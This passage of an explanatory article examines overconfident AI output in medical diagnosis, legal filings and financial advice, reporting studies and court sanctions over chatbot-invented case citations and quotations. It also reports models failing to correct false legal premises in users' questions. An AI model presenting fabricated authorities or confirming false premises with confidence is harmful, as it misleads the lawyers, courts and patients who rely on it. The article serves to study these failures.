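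A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases implies 10 points per case. Suppose two systems would each diagnose 120 cases correctly if they had to answer all of them. The first answers every case with top confidence, so it earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. The second says "I don't know" in 50 cases it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right, and answers the rest with top confidence. It earns 1,100 points and loses 300, for a total of 800. The second system scores twice as high even though it diagnoses 55% of the cases correctly, compared with 60% for the first.

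At top confidence, an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its diagnosis has more than a 50% chance of being right. That is a low bar for a diagnosis that nobody else will check. The Decoder does not give the points for the middle confidence levels. If gains and losses both scale with stated confidence, a model that is 60% sure would still maximize its expected score by claiming full confidence. The test would then reward knowing when to answer more than calibration.

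The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A system that answered every case with top confidence would need about 149 right answers to match the radiologists and 138 to match Fable 5, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 11 or 12 more right answers in 200 cases.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, but it did not have the highest score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing uncertain cases to a specialist. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. A hospital that chooses a model for its accuracy or medical training could therefore end up with one that rarely flags uncertainty.

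These results are preliminary. As of July, the lab had announced a full paper analysing the types of error but had not published it. The cases are also likely to be harder than those in ordinary practice. The lab built the first version of the test from 50 difficult cases, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. On that version, GPT-5 got 30% right and Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Accuracy was improving quickly, but these results don't show whether calibration was also improving.

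### Confidence during a consultation

Exam questions and radiology tests present a case all at once. In a consultation, the patient mentions one or two symptoms and the doctor learns the rest by asking questions, so the doctor's confidence should start low and rise as evidence accumulates.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimates by revealing cases in stages. The 583 cases came from three collections: synthetic patient records converted into conversations, real conversations between doctors and patients, and exam cases without the answer options. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis after seeing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information, and accuracy rose steadily with each step. The paper compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, only 11 of which work without access to a model's internals.

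When GPT-4.1 was simply asked for a confidence figure, its average confidence at the six stages had a correlation of at least 0.98 with its accuracy in all three collections. This is encouraging, but it shows only that confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy, not that the figures were calibrated. If a model's confidence rose from 90% to 95% while its accuracy rose in step from 20% to 70%, the correlation would be perfect, yet the model would be overconfident by 70 points at the start and 25 at the end.

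Stated confidence was less dependable for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. It did better than the other types of method on the two sets of conversations but poorly on the exam cases, where sampling consistency worked best. No type of method was reliably better across all three datasets.

Token probabilities, which worked well in Hamroun's study, were also less reliable here. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so its probability is a fairly direct measure of how strongly the model favors that answer. A diagnosis in free text may take several tokens. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but once the model had written it, the remaining tokens were almost certain. The average over all five was 0.754, which made the wrong diagnosis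 look fairly reliable.

Sampling consistency can also be misleading in medicine, because common diseases dominate the training text. If a patient reports only a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time it is sampled, although the fever could just as well come from a cold or pneumonia.

Even a correct diagnosis can deserve low confidence. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain and fever, the model's diagnosis is food poisoning, and that turns out to be the cause. Those two symptoms also fit appendicitis, so a careful doctor would want to ask more questions first. A test that marks only the final answer would still reward high confidence here.

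Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method that takes missing information into account. After the model suggests a diagnosis, MedConf retrieves medical texts about that condition and lists the expected symptoms with their importance. It then marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it or not mentioned, and bases its confidence on these labels. In their example, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The confidence is only 30% because several decisive symptoms have not come up. On the synthetic cases with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes some very weak methods, so MedConf's advantage over the best of the 27 is smaller.

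### Good final diagnoses, poor lists of possibilities

Before reaching a final diagnosis, doctors usually list the conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and order tests to narrow the list. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose AI models on both steps. In 2025 they gave the models 29 standard cases, revealed each one in stages, and had medical students score the answers against a medical reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

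Mass General Brigham reported that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. On the differential diagnosis, every model failed more than 80% of the time. However, 2 Minute Medicine notes that any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. That would presumably include a differential that listed four of the five correct conditions, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the lists would have misled a doctor.

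The study did not measure stated confidence, but it is relevant because doctors ordinarily express uncertainty through a differential diagnosis. If three conditions are plausible and a model names only one, its answer conveys more certainty than the evidence allows, even if it gives no confidence figure. The researchers say the models settle on single answers too early. Newer models generally did better, but not by much. Technology Networks reports that the two best models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored 78% on a combined measure of five kinds of clinical reasoning, while the weakest, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 64%.

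Maximin Lange of King's College London and his colleagues built a framework called BODHI that prompts a model to express doubt and seek context. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that BODHI raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Lange points out that his team has tested it only on written cases. Doctors also need the model to raise or lower its confidence according to the answer it gets.

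### What doctors do with a confident suggestion

A doctor who knows the subject can catch some errors that the confidence figure doesn't reveal. A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 measured how often this happens. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and her colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

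The researchers used two versions of this help. GPT-5 received the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the same details and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. Because both the model and the input changed, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the descriptions.

Higher-quality rationales from the model made readers more likely to accept both correct and incorrect suggestions. The odds of rejecting a correct suggestion fell (odds ratio 0.79), and the odds of accepting an incorrect one rose (odds ratio 1.71). At these ratios, a 30% chance of rejecting a correct suggestion would fall to 25%, and a 40% chance of accepting an incorrect one would rise to 53%.

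Two cases show both effects. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a serious fungal infection. Three of five readers initially chose the wrong diagnosis, but after the model suggested the right one with an excellent rationale, all five answered correctly. A 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported it with a detailed account of the scan. The researchers rated that rationale four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion, which from their side looked much like the correct one in the first case.

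Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54, which would reduce a 40% chance to about 26%). This is better evidence about professionals than the earlier experiments with volunteers, but ten readers is still a small sample.

Readers were more likely to handle a suggestion well when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82), though the effect was weaker among experts. Part of this effect may reflect differences between the two models used, GPT-4o and GPT-5. If GPT-5 was both more accurate and more confident, most of the confident suggestions would have come from the better model, and readers would have done well with them for that reason alone.

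Readers who were more confident in their own judgment accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80), but doctors can be overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew-language news article, describes an Israeli study in which clinicians' accuracy on difficult X-rays fell to about 37% while their confidence stayed very high. Doctors who are this overconfident may resist the model's correct suggestions as well as its errors. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch a model's confident errors need them most in the cases where the doctors' own confidence is least reliable.

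The doctor's skill also affects the quality of the model's answer. In another study reported by AuntMinnie, twelve readers described 40 brain scans in writing, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. Less experienced doctors, who have the most to gain from help, therefore get worse suggestions and are less able to notice when those suggestions are wrong.

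A much larger data set offers weaker evidence on how doctors respond to confidence. In an abstract published by the University of Saskatchewan's medical school, Patel analyzed 40,285 treatment and follow-up decisions by 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The odds that a radiologist recommended treatment or follow-up were 15.7 times as high when the AI system's confidence was above the median as when it was below. This ratio could overstate the AI's influence, because "confidence" here may mean the predicted probability of disease, and radiologists would recommend more follow-up for patients with visible disease even without the AI. Having access to the AI raised the odds by only 6% to 12%.

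Physicians still diagnosed better with a language model's help in a randomized trial in Pakistan, described by Managed Healthcare Executive. The trial gave 58 physicians six written cases. Those with a model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. Overall, the model alone did better than the physicians who used it, but those physicians did better in about a third of the cases. The published summary gives no figures on stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether physicians knew when to overrule the model.

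Regular use of AI could weaken doctors' expertise, which may be the main safeguard. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. An observational study cannot rule out other causes, and the tool was an image detector, not a chatbot.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

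Patients have less information than doctors and are less able to judge the answer. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot. Researchers gave the chatbot a wide range of clinician-written cases and assessed its advice on how urgently each patient needed care. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In one scenario involving suicide, it failed to provide crisis resources.

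The advice was more accurate when the case included objective data such as vital signs or laboratory results, which many people at home don't have. Their first message to a chatbot probably resembles the earliest stage of Ren and colleagues' cases, with one or two symptoms and little else, when the models' diagnoses were least accurate.

Clinicians wrote the scenarios, so the test measures what the chatbot advises but not what patients do with the advice. A worried person might go to the hospital anyway, and another might describe the symptoms too vaguely to get advice even as good as the chatbot gave in the test. Patients may also overestimate how often such answers are right, as readers did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although those readers were not judging advice about their own health.

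Patients also have the least opportunity to learn from experience. A radiologist may see hundreds of AI suggestions in a month, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain once gets one answer and learns at most one outcome, which is too little to reveal even gross overconfidence. If the chatbot says the pain can wait and the patient recovers, the patient is likely to trust it more next time.

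### Why recovery does not prove the diagnosis right

Doctors see what happens to many of their patients, but they often cannot learn much from an outcome about whether a particular diagnosis was correct. This makes it hard for them to find out how reliable a system is.

The main reason doctors cannot easily detect overconfident diagnoses is that many patients get better whatever the diagnosis. Suppose an AI system makes 100 diagnoses of a minor infection, each with 95% confidence, and 60 are right. Of the 60 patients with the right diagnosis, 95% recover within two weeks. Of the other 40, 85% recover in the same time because their real illness clears up without the correct treatment. The doctor sees 57 + 34 = 91 recoveries, although only 60 diagnoses were right.

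A recovery is therefore very weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Of the 91 patients who recovered, 57 (63%) had the right diagnosis, barely more than the 60% among all 100. But a doctor who counts each recovery as a success will conclude that the system is right 91% of the time, close to its stated confidence of 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated system would make nine or more errors in about 6% of such runs, so overconfidence of 35 points would look like slightly bad luck.

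The nine patients who don't recover are more informative, since six of them were misdiagnosed. The other three did badly despite a correct diagnosis. The doctor cannot tell these groups apart without further tests, and may not see the patients again if they go to another clinic.

Delayed feedback makes it even harder for doctors to learn when to trust a system's stated confidence. If a system confidently labels a small tumor harmless, the error may be discovered only after the tumor has grown, perhaps years later and in another hospital. By then the provider has probably replaced the model, and the doctor who accepted the answer may never hear about the error. The volunteers in *Learning to Trust* saw each outcome immediately, but a doctor who gets feedback two years late, and for only a few patients out of hundreds, has much less chance to learn.

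Treatment can also hide whether a confident prediction was correct. Suppose a system is 95% confident that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the infection never appears. Either the treatment worked or there was never an infection to treat. The record fits both explanations, so a false alarm can look like a successful treatment. Missed infections are easier to detect because an untreated infection usually becomes apparent, so a hospital that learns mainly from bad outcomes will notice missed cases more often than unnecessary treatment.

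If a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis and writes it in the patient's record, colleagues may repeat it. Anyone who later compares the system's answers with the recorded diagnoses will count that answer as correct. A second AI system reviewing the first will not catch the error if both make the same mistakes. Lange warns that doctors who rely on AI to check AI will end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them".

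Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing models on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, as in the study of brain scans. This gives them a reliable answer key, but it excludes patients whose illness nobody ever identified. High confidence is hard to justify in those cases, and these tests cannot measure how confident a model would have been about them.

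## Why do confident legal errors get past lawyers, and who catches them?

Confident legal errors get past lawyers because a citation to an invented case looks just like any other, and because subtler errors take hours of reading to find. In litigation, opponents and judges catch some of what lawyers miss, and they find invented cases most easily. They never see most contracts or private advice.

### Three kinds of error and what they cost to find

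Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, such as earlier judgments and statutes. An AI system that cites a judgment can make three kinds of error.

A cited case may not exist, but one search by name or reference number is usually enough to reveal this. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer said that she had checked her citations by hand. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein did not believe her, because a manual check would have "instantly" exposed each fake citation.

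A brief may cite a real case but quote words that aren't in it, and someone has to open the judgment and look for them to find the error. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes briefs that repeatedly quoted a real judgment as saying that a claim isn't frivolous merely because the plaintiff lost. The judgment contains no such sentence and is about how to calculate attorneys' fees. The court did not expressly find that AI had written the briefs, but AI systems make the same kind of error.

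A brief may also cite a real case but misstate its holding, which is the ruling on the point that decided the case. It may say that a court reversed a sentence when the court upheld it, or rely on a ruling that a later court overturned. Finding these errors takes legal judgment, because the reader has to work out what the court decided, whether the ruling applies to the new facts and whether it is still good law.

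The table gives illustrative costs for a brief with 60 citations. It assumes that a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and that an error costs the lawyer $3,000 if someone discovers it. The $3,000 figure is the median in US cases where courts ordered lawyers to pay, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. As before, checking pays when the chance of error exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss.

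| Error | Time per citation | Cost per citation | Time for 60 citations | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 1 minute | $5 | 1 hour | 0.2% |
| False quotation | 5 minutes | $25 | 5 hours | 0.8% |
| Misstated or overturned holding | 30 minutes | $150 | 30 hours | 5% |

The last threshold applies only if someone is sure to discover the error. If opponents and judges notice only one misstated holding in ten, the lawyer's expected loss falls to $300 and the threshold rises to 50%. A lawyer who considers only the risk of a sanction therefore has little reason to do the most expensive check. But the error can still hurt the client, because a judge may reject an argument that rests on a misread case without mentioning the misreading.

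Courts also treat fabricated citations differently from real cases that a lawyer misdescribes. When Judge Gorenstein counted the fabricated citations, he left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading.

### How a citation expresses certainty

A legal citation gives the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, which suggests that someone has looked the case up. Lawyers use signals such as "see" and "cf." to show how directly a case supports a point, but they have no signal for a case that may not exist. A brief with 60 citations therefore implies that all 60 cases are equally certain to exist.

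Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks such errors, told the news agency AFP that legal citations always follow the same template. A language model can easily imitate that template. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers can only find out whether a case exists by checking.

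The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the papers in the LeTennier appeal contained 23 fake citations. In defense, the lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. But citing a case assures the court that it exists, so even by the lawyer's own figure, the papers were overconfident by 10 percentage points. The judges still had to check every citation to find the false ones. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations.

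### What lawyers relied on

The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their submission included at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what they claimed were the full opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

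UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls Mata the first high-profile case of its kind, although Charlotin lists four earlier ones. The lawyers erred partly by treating a longer answer as independent evidence. A full opinion looks more convincing than a citation, but both came from the system whose reliability was in question.

The errors in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) were harder to find. Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, represented a man appealing his sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and the tool drafted the main brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

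Every disputed authority was real, so a search for each one would have found nothing wrong. But three quotations were false, and the brief misstated two holdings. It claimed the court had reversed a longer sentence in United States v. Washington, when the court had upheld it. It also claimed the court had ruled for the defendant in United States v. Anthony because there was no evidence that he supervised anyone, when he had conceded that he was a supervisor and the court had ruled for him on a different point.

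The judges found these errors themselves, with some luck. They first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

Experience and large teams do not always prevent AI errors in legal filings. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion with AI-generated errors. It contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

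Sullivan & Cromwell had relied on a review process that should have caught the AI hallucinations in its court filing. The firm told the judge that it had not followed its own protocols, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review also missed the errors before filing. The firm's list of corrections ran to three pages.

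### Reviews that do not check the cases

An Illinois case shows how several people can review a brief without anyone reading the authorities it cites. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner with eleven years' experience who used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She knew that other partners would review it, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Lawyers at the firm, including the one who used ChatGPT, had published articles about the danger of using AI without verifying its output.

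The opposing lawyers first reported one invented case. The lead lawyer replied that it was only one of the 58 cases in the brief, implying that the other 98% were sound. The opposing lawyers then looked more closely and identified 14 instances where a cited case did not support the point. If each involved a different case, only about three quarters of the citations were sound. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

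Other lawyers have relied on AI to do the checking. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, Flycatcher, in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. The reviews probably caught few or no invented cases, because if each round had independently caught half of them, the first draft would have needed about 112 for 14 to remain.

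In a Louisiana case that The Straits Times also reports, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and then filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven false or misrepresented quotations. A model is a weak check on its own work, especially since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

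### What the count of court cases measures

Charlotin's database lists court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors in legal filings. It contained 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. Vaquill AI reports that the total had reached 2,184 by October 12, including 1,492 in the United States. Of the US cases, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. The US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

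These figures do not show whether the problem is still accelerating, because a running total grows even when new cases become less frequent. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters. Lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every incident.

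The database also cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. A filing normally appears in it only if it contains an error, someone notices, and a judge discusses the matter in a decision. The expected number of entries is therefore

entries = N × e × d × w

where N is the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share with an error, d is the share of those errors that someone detects, and w is the share of detected errors that a judge writes about. Suppose that lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents and judges write about half of the errors that come to light. If 2% of the documents contain an error and courts or opponents detect half of them, the database gains 500 entries. It also gains 500 if 10% contain an error and they detect only a tenth. The count is the same, although the error rate is five times as high.

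Charlotin told NPR that he suspects there are "many, many, many more" cases than he has found (MPR News, 2025). In one entry, a Kansas court issued a warning in January 2026 without establishing whether a brief contained invented material. Charlotin then ran the brief through his own software, which flagged at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

The database probably undercounts misrepresented cases most, because they are the hardest errors to find. According to Legal Reader, the legal forms company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresented cases and 20% were false quotations. If courts and opponents found 90% of invented citations but only 30% of misrepresented cases, then for every 100 errors on record there would be about 59 invented citations and 87 misrepresented cases, including those nobody caught.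 Nobody knows the real detection rates, but misrepresented cases would be the more common error if invented citations were found at just over twice the rate.

Filings also seem to get noticed mainly because they contain invented material. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a January 2026 version of the database, 47 involved at least one fabrication, and only two involved overturned case law. Farris is an exception, because the cited cases were real and a file name gave the filing away.

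### Who files these errors

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn studied 114 of the US cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Pfefferkorn looked up the size of each firm, which the database doesn't record. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total.

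This does not prove that lawyers in small firms make more errors with AI, because the study does not compare the 90% with small firms' share of court filings or their use of AI. But the figure is consistent with small firms finding it harder to check AI output. Lawyers who work alone often have no colleague to check a draft and may not be able to afford a full research subscription, as in Mata. Larger firms may catch more errors before filing, which keeps those errors out of the database.

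It is also hard to tell from the records which tools are safest. Courts identified the tool in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill AI's larger and later count, a tool is named in 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. About 57 involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often simply because more lawyers use it. Comparing error rates would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with each tool, including those without errors.

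### Tests of legal research tools

A controlled test avoids this problem because researchers check every answer. In the best-known test, Magesh and colleagues (2025) examined three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of real documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. The tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. They did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

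Those figures come from tests run in 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin calls the study outdated and says current tools are much better, although they still hallucinate. His judgment is based on wide experience rather than measurement, so it doesn't provide a new error rate.

Charlotin also traces how the companies described their products. In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, while explaining that it was not promising perfection. A lawyer who later quoted this advertising to a court as a reason for trusting the tool still had to pay a $3,500 fine. LexisNexis has since changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the title of the post. CoCounsel's original developer, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had claimed that the tool "does not make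 up facts", but Thomson Reuters now tells users to verify everything.

A working link shows that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the model has real ones to cite. But the model still writes the summary and can misstate the holding, as CoCounsel did in Farris. Better tools may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may be misstatements of real cases, which take the most work to find.

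Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* later gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against two case law databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step backward. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify.

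GPT-5.1's rate can't be compared directly with the higher 17% to 33% for the legal research tools, because Princeton measured errors per citation and Magesh and colleagues measured them per answer. If errors were independent, an answer with five citations would have a 29% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance. The figures therefore don't show whether a free chatbot is safer than a legal research tool.

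### Do models know when they are wrong about the law?

Error rates alone don't show whether these tools are overconfident. Law360 Canada's *Prevalence of AI hallucinations in the legal context* summarizes a study by Dahl and colleagues (2024) that addressed this question more directly. Hallucination rates on legal questions ranged from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The models could not always predict when they were hallucinating, and they often failed to correct a false legal assumption in the user's question. A lawyer who asks for cases to support a mistaken argument may therefore get a confident list of citations instead of a warning.

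The models in that study are several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The study's other findings are consistent with later results on general questions, but they don't show how overconfident a current model is about the law. The law school admission puzzles that Michael and colleagues used don't show this either, because they required no knowledge of the law.

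Court records cannot fill this gap because briefs seldom include the model's stated confidence, and judges investigate briefs that look suspicious rather than a random sample.

Even a confidence figure that is calibrated for one kind of error may mislead a lawyer about another. Suppose that 95% of the cases a model cites exist, that it quotes 90% of the real ones accurately, and that 80% of the accurately quoted ones support the argument. Only 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of the citations are sound. A confidence figure of 95% would be calibrated for whether the cases exist, but a lawyer who took it as the chance that a citation is safe to use would overestimate that chance by 27 percentage points. A useful test of legal calibration would therefore measure each kind of error separately.

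### Feedback from opponents and judges

Litigation can provide the outcome feedback that people need to learn when to trust an AI system. Opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in a brief, and judges have their own reasons to check it. Feedback can arrive within days, as it did for Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed its motion on April 9 and apologized on April 18. Lawyers who find errors can also receive money for it. In October 2026, the judge in Flycatcher ordered the lawyer who had filed the fake citations to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported them.

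Feedback on these errors comes from people who read the cited authorities, not from the outcome of the case. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite citing invented cases, because they were right on the merits. The Louisiana judge who found seven bad quotations still granted part of the motion. Winning a case is therefore weak evidence that the citations were sound, just as a patient's recovery is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

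Even clear feedback does not always change behavior. When the court in Flycatcher demanded an explanation for the false citations, the lawyer's response contained another false citation. He then proposed a brief that cited another invented case. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who were involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. Some of those filings may have been written before the first error came to light.

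Judges also make these errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a federal judge's law clerk used AI to draft an order. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to people who did not exist. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge. A state judge in Oklahoma admitted that an order he had drafted with help from ChatGPT cited two fictitious cases. If nobody appeals or checks such an order, the error can stand, and lawyers may later cite an order that relies on a fictitious case.

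Contracts and legal advice get much less scrutiny. The other party's lawyer usually reads a draft contract but has little reason to point out a mistake that benefits their client. A private memo that tells a company its plan is lawful may have no outside reader. If no regulator or rival challenges the plan, nobody will find out whether the advice was right.

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to draft 1,000 contracts with the same type of clause, and a court would not enforce that clause in 100 of them. Over the next ten years, 2% of the contracts lead to a dispute over the clause, and the faulty ones are no more likely to do so than the rest. The firm will then have learned of about two of the 100 faulty clauses. If it treats every undisputed contract as sound, it will estimate the error rate at 0.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

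## Why is overconfident financial advice hard to recognise even afterwards?

Overconfident financial advice is hard to recognise even afterwards because investment results depend on chance as well as skill, so investors often profit from bad advice and lose money on good advice. They also see only how their own portfolio performed, not what different advice would have earned. Neither problem applies to questions with a definite answer, such as those about a tax rule or a figure in a company filing, but someone still has to check the answer to find an error.

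In a survey of about 950 US adults, 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026, *AI Financial Advice*).

### How long returns take to expose bad advice

Suppose a chatbot recommends a portfolio that costs an investor one percentage point a year compared with a suitable benchmark, such as a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. The portfolio's yearly result also varies around the benchmark by chance, with a standard deviation of five points. The number of years needed to expose the fault is

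n ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ]²

where σ is the chance variation and δ is the yearly cost of the advice, both in percentage points. The constants set the same 5% and 80% standard as before. With σ = 5 and δ = 1, the investor needs about 155 years of returns.

The bad portfolio beats the benchmark in 42% of single years, 26% of ten-year periods and 19% of 20-year periods, so it often looks good. Checking monthly results doesn't help, because the cost falls to a twelfth of a point per month while chance variation shrinks much less. Comparing results with customers who hold the same portfolio doesn't help either, since they have the same lucky and unlucky years.

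King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates that a 1% annual fee would reduce the 20-year value of a £100,000 investment from £230,700 to about £190,300. An investor can find a fee in the paperwork, but an equal loss from bad advice looks like bad luck. Worse advice would be much quicker to detect, taking about six years if it reduced returns by five percentage points a year.

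Now suppose the chatbot also says it is 90% confident that the portfolio will beat the benchmark over ten years. The true chance is 26%, so the chatbot is overconfident by 64 percentage points. About a quarter of the investors who follow the advice will still see the prediction come true. The others will see it fail once, which would happen one time in ten even if the 90% were accurate.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, found a similar problem with real prices. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 270 times in total how to invest $10,000. The recommended portfolios had over 93% in US equities, compared with 59% in a world index fund, and up to 28% in the three most heavily traded stocks, compared with 9%. Yet over the next 18 months, only Copilot's portfolios had clearly worse risk-adjusted returns than the fund. The returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's did not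 differ significantly from the fund's, probably because technology stocks did well. An investor who judged the advice by its returns would not have noticed how concentrated the portfolios were.

The financial advice that Winder and colleagues studied was moderately to highly assertive, and about 95% of it came with a disclaimer, typically telling the investor to do more research or consult an adviser. Because almost every answer had a disclaimer, investors couldn't use disclaimers to tell which advice was doubtful. The study measured how assertive the advice was but not how much certainty the evidence justified, so its results don't show how overconfident the advice was.

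### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Researchers can simulate the results of financial advice instead of waiting years for actual returns. Choukhmane and colleagues asked survey respondents to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking about spending and one asking about investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22 to 89.

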